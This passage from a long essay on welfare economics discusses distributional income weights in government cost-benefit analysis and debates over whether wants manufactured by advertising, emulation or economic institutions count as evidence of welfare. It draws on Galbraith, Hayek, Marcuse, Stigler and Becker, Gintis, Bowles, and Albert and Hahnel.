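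I find Robbins's point hard to answer as logic, and it counts against the log-income example, which assumes that everyone has the same utility function. But it counts at least as much against the unweighted sum. A ministry that treats 100 euros as worth the same to two people when judging what is best for society is also comparing their utilities, which Robbins says nobody can do. Someone who takes Robbins strictly is left with Pareto's standard, which almost nothing that governments do can meet. That standard is a poor guide in other ways too, since Heinzerling and Ackerman cite a proof that an economy can be efficient in Pareto's sense while some of its people starve.

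In daily life, almost everyone believes that such comparisons are possible. A parent with one pill and two children, one with a fever and one with a slight headache, thinks they can tell which child needs it more. Comparisons between strangers are much rougher, but they may be good enough when one person earns twenty times as much as the other.

### Weights, and what governments now do

The direct remedy is to multiply each bid by a weight that falls as income rises. Heinzerling and Ackerman remarked in 2007 that one might defend WTP expressed as a share of income, though they knew of nobody who had proposed it. With logarithmic utility, that share is almost exactly the gain g. The current Green Book contains a more general version. HM Treasury gives each income group the weight

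(median income of the nation ÷ median income of the group)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. The exponent is an estimate of how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. An exponent of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, and an exponent of 0 gives everybody the same weight.

If the national median is 30,000, the two bids of 99.50 and 199.90 come out as follows.

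| Exponent | Her weighted bid (income 10,000) | His weighted bid (income 200,000) | Hers divided by his |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.50 | 199.90 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 298.50 | 29.99 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 415 | 17.0 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 517 | 11.6 | 45 |

The exponent can't be estimated from purchases like the commuter's. Richard Layard and colleagues estimated the figure of 1.3 in 2008 from surveys of how happy people say they are, evidence that Robbins would not have accepted. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and adopts 1.0 for comparing people today with richer people in the future. The government therefore uses a different exponent between generations than between rich and poor households. The size of her advantage is very uncertain, but her bid overtakes his at any exponent above about 0.23, so when incomes are this far apart, an analyst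 can be fairly sure which project does more good.

Robinson recalls in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that federal agencies in the United States have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget tells them how in Circular A-4. The edition of 9 November 2023 let agencies use income weights, with a formula like the British one and an exponent of 1.4. Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank, supported this option in a comment on the draft and objected to how agencies had treated transfers of money. When the first Trump administration proposed in 2019 to restrict food assistance, its analysis counted billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from the recipients to the government, and in an unweighted sum the government's savings cancel out the recipients' losses.

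The economist Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for the government, called the weights its most problematic component. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, he argues that they turn benefit-cost analysis away from its role as a test of efficiency. That is true, but it will trouble only those who think the test was measuring the right thing. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* raises a stronger objection, about how agencies value lives. Richer people will pay more to avoid a risk of death, and the office assumed that this exactly offsets their lower weight, so that everyone's safety counts the same. If WTP rises more slowly with income than the weights fall, a consistent analyst would have to count a rich person's safety for less than a poor person's.

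The revised circular, which contained the weights, applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until the office rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Some other accounts give January, when President Trump ordered the change. The 2003 edition, which has no such weights, then took effect again. Circular A-94, a sister document on federal spending, contained the same formula. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, revoked that circular on 8 April and restored the 1992 version.

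Britain has kept distributional weights, although unweighted figures remain the default. Under the Green Book, analysts should estimate the effects on different groups' welfare when a project aims to redistribute or has highly significant distributional effects, and if they apply weights they must show the unweighted results alongside. The Green Book values a reduced risk of death at an average across the population, so a poor person's safety counts as much as a rich person's, whatever either would pay. In practice, the main difficulty is often working out who gains. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits pass from one market into another. If a new rail line lets landlords near the stations raise their rents, a commuter who saves twenty minutes a day may lose most of the value of that time to a richer landlord,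 and the ministry would then have weighted the benefit by the wrong person's income.

Even perfect weights would correct only for purchasing power. The woman on 10,000 would bid less because she has less, even if every want in the economy were authentic. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, criticises the American reform on other grounds, arguing that the officials who wrote it still treated people and their preferences as given from outside the economy. A weight changes how much her bid counts in the same way whether she came to want the thing by herself or a seller persuaded her to want it.

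## The argument that production creates the wants it satisfies

Suppose a phone company spends a year persuading the commuter that she needs its new phone and then sells her one for 600 euros. In *The Affluent Society*, the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that a payment like this is worse evidence of a benefit than a payment for something like a winter coat. If the company produced the want as well as the phone, the sale does not show that she is better off than if it had produced neither.

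### The dependence effect

Galbraith started from a principle economists accepted, that an extra loaf is worth less to someone with plenty of bread than to someone who is hungry. By the same reasoning, extra production should matter less and less as a country grows richer and its people move on to less pressing wants. Economists avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. In their view, no measurement can show that a man gained more from the roof he got yesterday than from the cable television he gets today. Robbins had raised the same doubt about comparing two people. Galbraith thought the economists' position contrary to common sense but admitted that he could not disprove it. So he attacked a different assumption, that wants begin with the consumer, or at least that economists need not ask where they come from.

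His argument runs as follows:

1. The case for producing more in a rich society is that people urgently want more goods.
2. The process that satisfies many of these wants also creates them.
3. A want created in this way is not urgent independently of that process.
4. So satisfying it is no proof that anyone has gained.

Galbraith called the dependence of wants on output the dependence effect. He said that it did not apply to all goods, and that his argument required only that it apply to a substantial part of them.

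Galbraith thought that odd wants, and even wants with frivolous or immoral origins, could be worth satisfying. He objected only when the process of satisfying wants also created them. He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. Anyone who found the goods to satisfy that passion would deserve applause. But if the man had first cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith compared such efforts to those of a squirrel running to keep up with a wheel that its own running turns.

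A household has 10 things and wants 12. Production rises until it has 15, but its neighbours and advertisers have taught it to want 17, so it is still two short. If demons had made it want 17 from the start, the same rise in production would have cut the shortfall from seven to two. This comparison assumes that only the shortfall matters. If the household also enjoys its five new things, it has gained in both cases, but the number of wants satisfied no longer measures the gain.

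### Neighbours and advertisers

Wants can grow with production even if nobody intends it. When one household buys a new car, the household next door begins to want one, a process economists call emulation. Galbraith drew on John Maynard Keynes, who had said that people feel some needs whatever their neighbours have and others only because they want to be ahead of their neighbours, and that the second kind may be insatiable. He also relied on the work of James Duesenberry, which Ackerman (1997) describes in *Foundations of Economic Theories of Consumption*. Duesenberry argued that households with the same real income saved less as the years went by because spending depends on a household's income relative to other people's. When those around it grow richer, a household whose own income has not changed sees better goods more often and spends more to keep up. The idea owes something to Thorstein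 Veblen, who coined "conspicuous consumption" and, as Ackerman explains, thought that spending on status could expand indefinitely without a net increase in satisfaction.

Galbraith held that the central function of advertising is "to create desires", and that businesses plan their spending on creating demand as carefully as their spending on production. In a later edition he put American advertising in 1987 at about 110 billion dollars, while granting that not all of it went on creating wants. The sum is evidence that firms expect advertising to be profitable, but it is weaker evidence of what advertising does. If two detergent makers each spend a million dollars to win the other's customers, the public may want no more detergent than before. Only measurement can show how common such cases are.

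Galbraith claimed that production creates wants and that the wants it creates are weak. These claims need separate defences. He defended the second by arguing that a hungry man doesn't need to be told he wants food, and that persuasion works only on people too comfortable to know what they want. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a tobacco company may help to start a habit, and the craving that follows can be as strong as hunger.

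He also thought that a created want, however strong, cannot justify the process that created it. He imagined a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The injured people need those beds badly, yet the full wards are no evidence that the doctor serves the town well. This is by far the stronger of the two claims, and it holds even where nobody's tastes have changed, since the pedestrians valued their health all along. Similarly, if the company that sells the commuter her fast ticket also owned the flats whose rents drove her out to the suburb, her extra 4 euros would be weak evidence that the company had done her a service.

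### Galbraith and the radicals

According to a reference article from EBSCO, economists usually class Galbraith as an institutionalist, someone who explains economic behaviour by social institutions and culture, and often as a Keynesian too. His remedy was a larger public sector. He observed that Americans had clean houses and filthy streets, and that advertisers praised vacuum cleaners while nobody praised street cleaners. "We do not manufacture wants for goods we do not produce," he wrote, so a society guided by manufactured wants would neglect whatever nobody sold.

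Later radical economists made a larger claim than Galbraith. In *The Affluent Society*, he blamed salesmanship and imitation for the desire for marginal goods in a rich society. An economist could accept his whole argument and conclude only that America should tax more and build better schools. The radicals also traced wants to work, class and ownership, and they argued that these wants help keep those arrangements in place.

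### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist and a leading defender of free markets, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted that production creates wants, and thought the point truer than Galbraith had realised. He suggested that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. He argued that if a desire were unimportant because it was not innate, all of human culture would be unimportant.

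Hayek's best example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for books, and even employ writers to help. By the reasoning of the dependence effect, literature should have no independent value, because the process of satisfying the want for it also creates that want. Hayek thought this absurd and concluded that the argument was invalid.

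Galbraith's boldest claim was that goods nobody would want without contrivance have zero utility "ex contrivance", that is, once the contrivance is left out. This does not show that the goods are worthless to people who have come to want them. Insulin is worth nothing to people without diabetes, but it is still valuable to a diabetic. Similarly, a reader who has come to love Trollope gets something real from his next novel, even if someone else taught her to enjoy him.

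Hayek's example is less effective against the narrower claim that a created want cannot by itself justify the process that created it. A school cannot justify teaching children to love novels by pointing to their demand for novels, since the teaching created that demand. A defender has to say that novels make children more sympathetic to other people, or give them pleasure for decades, or that almost everyone who acquires the taste is glad of it. These are good reasons, but none can be inferred from what people pay. Hayek relies on his readers to agree that literature is valuable, and most will, but in agreeing they use a standard other than the satisfaction of existing wants. Readers who apply the same standard to a breakfast cereal might reach a different conclusion.

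Hayek also argued that all producers try to shape wants but none can determine them, because each competes with the others and with everything else that influences the buyer, including the example of friends. In his view, producers' combined but uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the environment in which tastes form. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity". Textbook writers made a similar point with the Edsel, a Ford car that the public declined to buy, though Galbraith remarked forty years later that it seemed to have disappeared from the textbooks.

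The failure of the Edsel shows that a large firm can misjudge its customers. But competition between sellers protects a buyer only from each seller's own influence, not from the influence they share. Ford, its rivals, furniture shops and travel agents promote different purchases, but they all encourage her to spend. Very few of them would gain if she worked a day less each week and went for walks. If their influences partly cancel out between brands but add up in favor of spending over leisure, her purchases may be a fair guide to which car suits her but a poor guide to whether she is better off with the car or the extra day. Whether the influences do add up this way is a factual question, and neither man had the evidence to settle it.

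Hayek also denied that foolish spending shows a lack of pressing needs. He recalled a once-familiar type of European who went without enough food in order to dress respectably. The clothes may have been a misguided purchase, but these people were still hungry, so their spending did not show that they had more income than they could use. This is a sound objection to inferring that people have enough because they buy contrived things. But buying the clothes is still poor evidence of what these people most needed.

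### An argument for redistribution

The economist A. C. Pigou had argued that moving income from rich to poor increases total welfare. That argument requires comparing one person's satisfactions with another's, which Robbins objected to. In *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, Alexander Douglas (2016) argues that Galbraith could use the dependence effect to defend redistribution without any such comparison.

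Suppose, for example, that a rich household spends its last 1,000 euros each year on things it wants only because sellers have persuaded it to. The government takes the 1,000 euros, the sellers stop promoting those things, and a poor family spends the money on food. The family gains and the household loses nothing it would have missed, so nobody has to weigh the household's loss against the family's gain.

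If advertising continues after the tax, the household still wants things it can no longer afford, which is Robbins's problem again. Redistribution works better when wants come from emulation, because if the government taxes every household on a rich street by the same amount, none of them falls behind its neighbours. In either case the tax has to fall on spending that the household would not miss, and a tax office cannot tell which spending that is. This reading of Galbraith is also open to dispute, since Douglas acknowledges that Galbraith claimed to favour public spending rather than redistribution as such. However, Galbraith wrote in his introduction to the fortieth-anniversary edition that he would now put more emphasis on inequality.

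### Marcuse and the tribunal

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who drew on Marx and Freud, made a more sweeping charge in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He divided needs into true and false, and defined false needs as those that particular social interests impose on a person to repress him, and that perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He counted most prevailing needs as false, including the needs to relax, to have fun and to consume as advertisements suggest. He held that only vital needs, for food, clothing and housing at the level a culture can provide, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

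Galbraith asked whether the process that satisfies a want also created it. Marcuse also asked what effect the want has. A man who works overtime to pay for a better car, and needs the car to feel that the overtime was worthwhile, may be entirely content. Marcuse saw this contentment as part of the problem, because it removes the man's reason to ask whether anyone still needs to work so hard. He called this condition "euphoria in unhappiness". On this view, a customer's satisfaction is not evidence in the system's favour, and income weights and better information would not make her payments a more reliable measure of value.

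The obvious objection is that somebody has to decide which needs are false. Marcuse raised it himself, asking, "What tribunal can possibly claim the authority of decision?" He answered that no tribunal can. Individuals must decide for themselves, but only once they are free to give their own answer. As long as they are indoctrinated and manipulated, he argued, their answer is not their own.

That answer avoids putting an official in charge of other people's desires, but it leaves nobody able to answer the question now. It also gives no way to tell when people have become free. Imagine a typist who reads *One-Dimensional Man*, thinks about it for a year, and decides that she likes her car and her television. If Marcuse accepts her verdict, these needs were not false in her case. If he replies that she is still indoctrinated, then agreeing with him has become the test of freedom, and no answer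 she could give would count against the theory. His remark that imposed needs remain what they were from the beginning, however much a person comes to identify with them, suggests he would give the second, less attractive reply. The remark is also open to Hayek's objection, because it makes a want's origin decisive whatever the want has since become.

A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Marcuse gave some public standards, such as meeting everyone's vital needs and progressively reducing toil and poverty, that people can apply without settling whether anyone's desires are authentic. One can find out whether a new kind of consumption keeps people at work longer, and whether people who have tried shorter hours for less pay want to go back. Such evidence could count against either the radicals or the liberals.

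Marcuse anticipated the objection that he overrated the media's influence, and replied that people's conditioning begins long before they encounter radio and television. He took the fact that a worker and his boss enjoy the same programme, or that a typist is as well made up as her employer's daughter, as proof that people of every class now share the needs that preserve the existing order. A study finding that advertisements have little effect would therefore seriously weaken Galbraith's argument but hardly affect Marcuse's. This makes Marcuse's position more secure, but it also means that he needs some other evidence for it.

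### Keeping tastes fixed

The University of Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite view. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, including implicit prices.

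These hidden prices come from a different picture of the household, in which people use concert tickets or cigarettes to produce what they ultimately want, such as musical enjoyment or calm. Suppose an hour of the commuter's time is worth 20 euros and she is new to opera. An hour in the theatre yields her one unit of enjoyment, at a cost of 20 euros. After fifty evenings she can follow the plot and tell the singers apart, and an hour yields two units at 10 euros each. She goes more often because enjoyment has become cheaper to produce, though her taste for it has not changed. Stigler and Becker call her accumulated skill consumption capital. They add that the early evenings cost her less than they seem to, because they are partly an investment in later ones.

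Harmful addictions work in reverse, because past use destroys the capital. If a cigarette gives a new smoker 10 units of calm and a seasoned one 5, the seasoned smoker pays twice as much for each unit. If she cuts back only from 10 units to 8, she now needs 1.6 cigarettes instead of one, so she smokes more and gets less calm. Stigler and Becker, whose own example is heroin, say that a user who accurately foresaw all this is better off than if someone had prevented her from using the drug, but a fifteen-year-old smoking a first cigarette is unlikely to have such foresight.

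They treat advertising in the same way, in direct opposition to Galbraith. Suppose someone buys x units of a product at price p and believes that each unit will bring her g units of what she really wants. She then expects to get Z = g × x, and each unit of Z costs her p ÷ g. If a handbag costs 300 euros and she believes it will bring her 10 units of prestige, she pays 30 euros a unit. If a campaign convinces her that it will bring 15, prestige from this handbag costs her 20 euros a unit. She is then keener to buy, or the maker can raise the price to 450 euros and leave her paying 30 a unit as before. Advertising has changed the price of prestige as she perceives it, but her taste for prestige is the same.

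How far this reassures a liberal economist depends on whether g is accurate. Stigler and Becker allow that the knowledge advertising supplies may be "real or fancied". If the bag brings only 10 units, she pays the extra 150 euros because of a false belief, and step 3 fails even though her tastes have not changed. Their account of fashion is even more awkward for the liberal economist. They treat social distinction as scarce, so one person's gain in it is generally other people's loss, and they say people are often "forced" to follow new fashions because others have. If everyone on a street spends another 1,000 euros on distinction and nobody moves up, each has bought something she wanted at a price she was willing to pay, but none has gained. Their account therefore yields the emulation half of the dependence effect, even though it assumes that tastes never change.

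### Could evidence count against fixed tastes?

Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that economists should judge it by how much it helps to explain. Some of the models they build with it make testable predictions. Their theory of addiction implies that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use only slightly. They also expect fashion to matter more in richer countries, and older people to adapt less than the young to a permanent change, because older people have more capital invested in their old ways and fewer years in which to earn a return on new skills.

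A failed prediction, however, would count against the particular model and not the general thesis, because nobody observes consumption capital directly. If a man suddenly loses interest in opera, an economist can say that his stock of musical capital fell or that some rival pleasure became cheaper, and some path of hidden prices will always fit. Sen's critics could save the consistency of choice in much the same way, by redescribing the options after the event. The thesis could be properly tested if someone measured the hidden quantities separately, for instance by testing how well listeners tell one performance from another and asking buyers what they believe a product will do. If an advertising campaign then raised what people would pay while their incomes, skills, beliefs and all the relevant prices stayed the same, the natural explanation would be that their tastes had changed.

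Stigler and Becker come close to conceding that no evidence could refute their hypothesis when they call it trivial, in the sense that it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as they can. That may be excellent advice for researchers, since saying "tastes changed" is an easy way to stop thinking. But a rule compatible with any evidence cannot show that advertisers leave tastes alone, so it does not answer the claim that advertisers change them.

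### Four meanings of "manufactured"

Much of this quarrel arises because people call wants "manufactured" in at least four senses. They may mean that a person learned the want, that other people caused it, that someone who profits from it caused it, or that the person would disown it if they learned its cause. The table applies each sense to typical cases of four tastes.

| Taste | Learned? | Caused by others? | Caused by someone who profits? | Disowned once its cause is known? |
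|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | Yes | Usually, by family or teachers | Slightly, by opera houses | Rarely |
| A new kind of phone | Yes | Yes, by makers and other users | Largely | Partly: she may keep the maps and regret the yearly upgrade |
| Cigarettes | Yes, before the body comes to depend on them | Often, by friends | Often, by tobacco companies | Often |
| A status brand | Yes | Yes, for as long as she wants it | Largely | It varies, since the admiration can be real |

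Every want in the table is *learned*, so that term cannot distinguish a taste for opera from a taste for cigarettes. Hayek's reply defeats any argument that relies on this sense alone. *Caused by others* is slightly narrower, because it excludes tastes people discover for themselves, as someone who moves to the coast may discover that she loves swimming in cold water. It does not distinguish good wants from bad ones either, since parents cause most of their children's tastes, including some of the best.

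When a seller profits from creating a want, the buyer's payment is weaker evidence that she benefits, just as a referee's praise is weaker evidence if the candidate paid for it. A teacher who passes on a love of opera earns the same salary whether or not her pupils ever buy a ticket, and she has some reason to stop if the lessons make them miserable. A phone maker earns money from the want it creates whether or not the phone improves anyone's life. The phone may still be very good. Similarly, an opera house that offers schools cheap matinees may benefit the children, even though it hopes to fill its seats in twenty years' time.

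Asking whether people disown a want comes closest to measuring welfare, and it needs no tribunal because each person judges her own wants. The test resembles Sen's idea that people rank their own preference rankings. If a smoker wishes she did not want cigarettes, there is reason to doubt that her spending on them measures a gain. But the test can mislead in both directions. A woman who learns that she took up opera to impress a snobbish boyfriend may be embarrassed by the cause and still be right to continue. And if Marcuse was right that an economy shapes the standards by which people judge their wants, some people will approve of wants that have harmed them.

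Private reflection by each buyer of a status brand cannot show whether the buyers would all prefer to be without it. Suppose ten colleagues each buy the same 300-euro handbag. Each knows exactly how the advertising works, and each, asked whether she disowns her want, truthfully says no, because she would look shabby without the bag while the other nine carry it. All ten might still prefer an office in which nobody had one. Their purchases don't show whether they would, so someone has to ask them to compare the whole arrangement, wants and handbags together, with a different one.

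## How preferences formed by the economy change the accounts

To compare one combination of wants and goods with another, an economist needs a theory in which the economy produces both. Herbert Gintis offered the beginnings of one in *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (1972). Bowles (2024), in *Herbert Gintis and the Societal Origins of Preferences*, describes its account of how preferences form as inspired by Marx. Galbraith had mostly blamed salesmen and neighbours for people's wants, but Gintis looked at work, schooling and consumption, from which people acquire their skills, attitudes, ambitions and tastes.

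### A close fit between supply and demand

According to *Herb Gintis on economics and welfare, political economy, and evolution* (2025), Gintis argued that parents and teachers prepare children for the economy they expect those children to live in, so an economy shapes its workers and consumers as much as they shape it.

A girl grows up in a town that builds roads and neglects its parks. She learns to drive at seventeen and takes a job she can reach only by car. At thirty she enjoys driving, would pay for a wider road, and never thinks about parks. By the standards of welfare economics, this counts in the town's favour, because an economy does well when the goods on offer match what people want. But her willingness to pay for the wider road is the same whether the town built roads because people wanted them or people came to want roads because the town had built them. The town deserves credit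 for the match in the first case, but in the second the match shows only that people adjusted.

Gintis therefore objected to judging institutions by the wants of people whom those institutions had formed. *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* (Albert and Hahnel 1990) quotes him calling this practice "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal linkages". He also distinguished between what a person would choose today, what she would choose after trying everything on offer, and a wider ranking that includes the tastes she would like to acquire. He thought purchases reflect the wider ranking, since someone may buy a book of poems in the hope of becoming a reader of poetry. As she changes, her purchases may look inconsistent over the years.

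This argument removes a piece of evidence in the economy's favour but adds none against it. People who move to a cold country and learn to ski have also adjusted to their surroundings, and many are happier for it. To show that adjustment has left people worse off, a critic has to explain how the adjustment works and what those people would otherwise have become.

### How work and school could change what people want

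In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles, Gintis's collaborator for half a century, surveys research on how the economy might shape preferences. He begins by separating preferences from behaviour, and counts something as a preference only if a person carries it into new situations. A worker who obeys because the foreman is watching is responding to an incentive. If she also prizes obedience in her children, her preferences may have changed.

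He identifies five ways economic institutions might change preferences. They can frame a choice, as when someone compares a service she buys with her other purchases but regards the same service as a right when her taxes pay for it. They can offer outside rewards that alter a person's own reasons for acting. They can affect which norms survive by determining whether people deal with each other once or for years. They set the tasks from which people learn habits of mind. And they influence how people pick up values from parents, teachers and each other.

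Some of the best evidence concerns the tasks people do at work. Over three decades, the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues studied workers in several countries, including samples of male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who made their own decisions at work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in bringing up their children. Independent men may choose jobs that allow independence, so the researchers also used data that followed people over time, and found that work and values influenced each other. Robert Karasek addressed the same problem by following Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The results were significant in eight of nine groups.

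The evidence on schools is thinner. In one American study from the early 1970s, supervisors gave higher ratings to employees whose workmates called them dependable, punctual and persevering, and lower ratings to those whose workmates called them creative or independent. A parallel study of high-school students found that the same traits predicted their grades after adjusting for test scores. Bowles warns against generalising from these findings. The studies also don't show that schools produce the traits they reward. Bowles says few of the five effects have evidence strong enough to convince a confirmed sceptic, though he finds most of them plausible.

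He also gives a small model of how a way of life can last even though people who follow it do worse. Suppose that a share p of a population works long hours to afford bigger houses, and everyone else works short hours. Young people copy partly whoever is better off and partly whatever is common. Let α be the weight they put on what is common, σ the strength of that pull, and k the share at which it favours neither way of life. The shares stop changing when

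ασ(p − k) = (1 − α) × (payoff from short hours − payoff from long hours).

If α and k are both one half, σ is 1 and p is 0.8, people with short hours are better off by 0.3. Long hours can persist anyway, because four people in five work them. The balance is stable only if a further spread of long hours would widen the payoff gap fast enough. An economist who judged long-hours workers' welfare by their purchases would miss the effect of imitation.

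### Two effects of every activity

Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel, two radical economists, set out to discover what changes in welfare economics when preferences are endogenous, meaning that they depend on the economy people live in and on what they did earlier. In their model, a person's characteristics C(t) in period t are her personality traits, skills, knowledge and values. Her satisfaction depends on these, on the goods she consumes, Q(t), and on the hours she spends at each kind of work, L(t):

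U(t) = U(C(t); Q(t), L(t)).

Each of a person's characteristics depends on what she consumed and what work she did in earlier periods. Her lifetime well-being is a weighted sum of her satisfaction in every period. An activity therefore affects her well-being both through the satisfaction it gives now, which Albert and Hahnel call its preference fulfilment effect, and through the change it makes to her later preferences, which they call its preference development effect.

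For example, suppose a piano lesson costs 10 euros and gives a girl 4 euros' worth of pleasure, but also makes the concerts she attends worth 1 euro more to her in each of the next twenty years. An analyst who counts only today's pleasure records a loss of 6 euros. Including the later pleasure, without discounting it, turns this into a gain of 14 euros. With cigarettes, the same omission could make the analyst overstate the benefit. Albert and Hahnel's Theorem 6.1 states generally that a theory which ignores development effects will misestimate how choices affect welfare. They do not think this need alarm mainstream economists, who had already corrected a similar omission with the theory of human capital. That theory counts the effect of training on a person's later earnings, and Albert and Hahnel add training's effect on her capacity for later enjoyment.

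The model is close to Stigler and Becker's, although they would say that the piano lessons added to the girl's consumption capital without changing her tastes. In both models, a fixed rule determines how much satisfaction a person gets from given goods and a given personal history. A Chicago economist could probably accept much of what follows with a change of vocabulary.

Unlike Marcuse, Albert and Hahnel refuse to call any want a "false need". People have basic needs for things like food, affection and self-esteem, but they always experience these needs as wants for particular things, such as a certain kind of food or car. Albert and Hahnel hold that once such a want exists, it is as urgent as the need behind it. But they also think that a person who fully satisfies one set of wants may be less satisfied than if she had developed and fully satisfied a different set, even if neither set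 is false.

According to their Theorem 6.2, people who understand how their tastes develop will cultivate tastes for what they expect to be cheap and let tastes for expensive things wither. For example, if the girl's parents expect concert tickets to become expensive and cinema tickets to stay cheap, they have a reason to spend less on piano lessons now, so that she will care less for concerts later. This is the opposite of conspicuous consumption, in which a high price makes a good more desirable. The theorem also shows that Gintis had grounds for suspicion, because people's wants can fit the prices they face even if nobody set those prices with their wants in mind.

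### Why the standard theorems survive

Mainstream welfare economics rests largely on three theorems about a perfectly competitive market economy. Under certain assumptions, such an economy has an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for everything. Any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient. And a society can reach any efficient outcome through markets if it first distributes wealth in the right way. Gintis argued that if the economy shaped people's preferences, there could be many equilibria, and that a state planning board would have to settle which future prices people should expect.

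Albert and Hahnel show in their Theorems 6.3 to 6.5 that all three results still hold if people foresee how their choices will change their tastes. They let each person rank whole lives, including everything she will consume and all the work she will do, with the effects on her tastes already taken into account. The usual proofs then apply to these rankings with little change. The result makes sense because, if an economy could supply every good at its true cost, people who cared what tastes they had could acquire the ones that suited them best given those costs.

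Albert and Hahnel think Gintis believed that some of the equilibria would be inefficient. If he did, their proof refutes him. He may also have worried that people would not know which of several possible futures to plan for. Assuming perfect foresight avoids this problem but does not solve it. Efficient equilibria can also differ in who does well, so a society might still have reason to choose between them.

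The proof that an equilibrium exists also needs a doubtful assumption called convexity, which rules out sudden jumps in what people buy when prices change slightly. Albert and Hahnel admit that endogenous preferences make such jumps more likely. For example, a few piano lessons may add almost nothing to a child's lifelong enjoyment of concerts, while several years of lessons may add a great deal. A small rise in the price of lessons could therefore lead a family to give them up altogether.

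Both of the other theorems assume that nobody's choices affect other people except through prices. Bowles gives a reason why endogenous preferences make the assumptions behind efficiency less plausible, although Albert and Hahnel see none. A person who acquires a habit of generosity benefits the people around her, and one who acquires a taste for smoking harms them. They have no contract with her about which tastes she will develop, so she need not take these effects into account. Bowles calls the result a kind of market failure. The ten colleagues with the same handbag harm each other in this way.

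Albert and Hahnel attach little importance to having rescued the theorems. To do so, they had assumed away every other source of inefficiency, which left an economy that adjusts perfectly to people's wishes. They call this a "marshmallow economy". No set of institutions is guaranteed to behave that way, so they then ask what happens when one price is wrong.

### One wrong price

Suppose a park visit and a car trip each cost society 10 euros in total, and a young woman buys at most one of each. She has time to cultivate only one taste. If she learns about birds and trees, a park visit will be worth 20 euros to her, and otherwise 12. If she becomes a keen driver, a car trip will be worth 18, and otherwise 11. The table gives her consumer surplus and the social surplus, which is what her purchases are worth to her minus what they cost society.

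| Price of a park visit | Taste she cultivates | What she buys | Her surplus | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Parks | Both | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | Cars | Both | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | Parks | Both | 7 | 11 |
| 14 | Cars | Car trip only | 8 | 8 |

When both prices equal true costs, cultivating the taste for parks is best for both her and society. Suppose the park operator charges 14. If her taste for parks were fixed, she would still buy both, and no surplus would be lost, because the extra 4 she pays would go to the operator. But she can now do better by cultivating the taste for cars, which leaves her with 8 instead of 7. The park then goes unused, and the social surplus falls from 11 to 8.

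She gains 1 by changing her taste while the operator loses 4, so her decision is sensible for her but wasteful overall. When the park charged only what it cost, her choice of taste didn't affect anyone else, which is why the efficiency theorem held. The overcharge also drives her away at a much lower price than if her tastes were fixed. She would pay up to 20 for a visit with a settled taste for parks, but if she can still choose her tastes, she gives parks up at any price above 13.

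Albert and Hahnel prove a more general version as Theorem 6.6. Their proof uses four activities, which in the example could be park visits, car trips, birdwatching classes that make parks more enjoyable, and driving lessons that make car trips more enjoyable. Only park visits cost more than they should. They consider five ways a person might respond, from letting her taste for parks decline to strengthening it so much that she visits more often than before, and show that four are irrational. If she expects to visit parks less because of the price, a birdwatching class will bring her less enjoyment later, so she takes fewer classes and more driving lessons. This further weakens her demand for parks. She ends up visiting them less than an economist would predict by treating her original tastes as fixed. If producers respond to demand, the town will also supply fewer parks.

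Albert and Hahnel also prove that the misallocation "snowballs". Suppose each year of birdwatching adds 1 euro to the value a person places on a park visit. Someone deterred by the overcharge will value a visit 1 euro less after one year, and 10 euros less after ten, than she would have at true prices. In Theorem 6.7, Albert and Hahnel show that her characteristics also move further and further from those she would have developed. They call this "self-warping", but insist that it is rational.

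The snowballing result is less secure than the direction of the change. Albert and Hahnel assume that people live for ever and count distant satisfaction as fully as present satisfaction. Total satisfaction over time will then usually have no finite value to maximise, so the formal argument needs some repair, perhaps a discount rate. If tastes fade without practice, or each extra year of classes adds less than the last, the gap may level off. They also measure the misallocation in quantities of goods, so a growing gap need not mean a growing loss of well-being, though in the parks example the unused park and the lost surplus go together.

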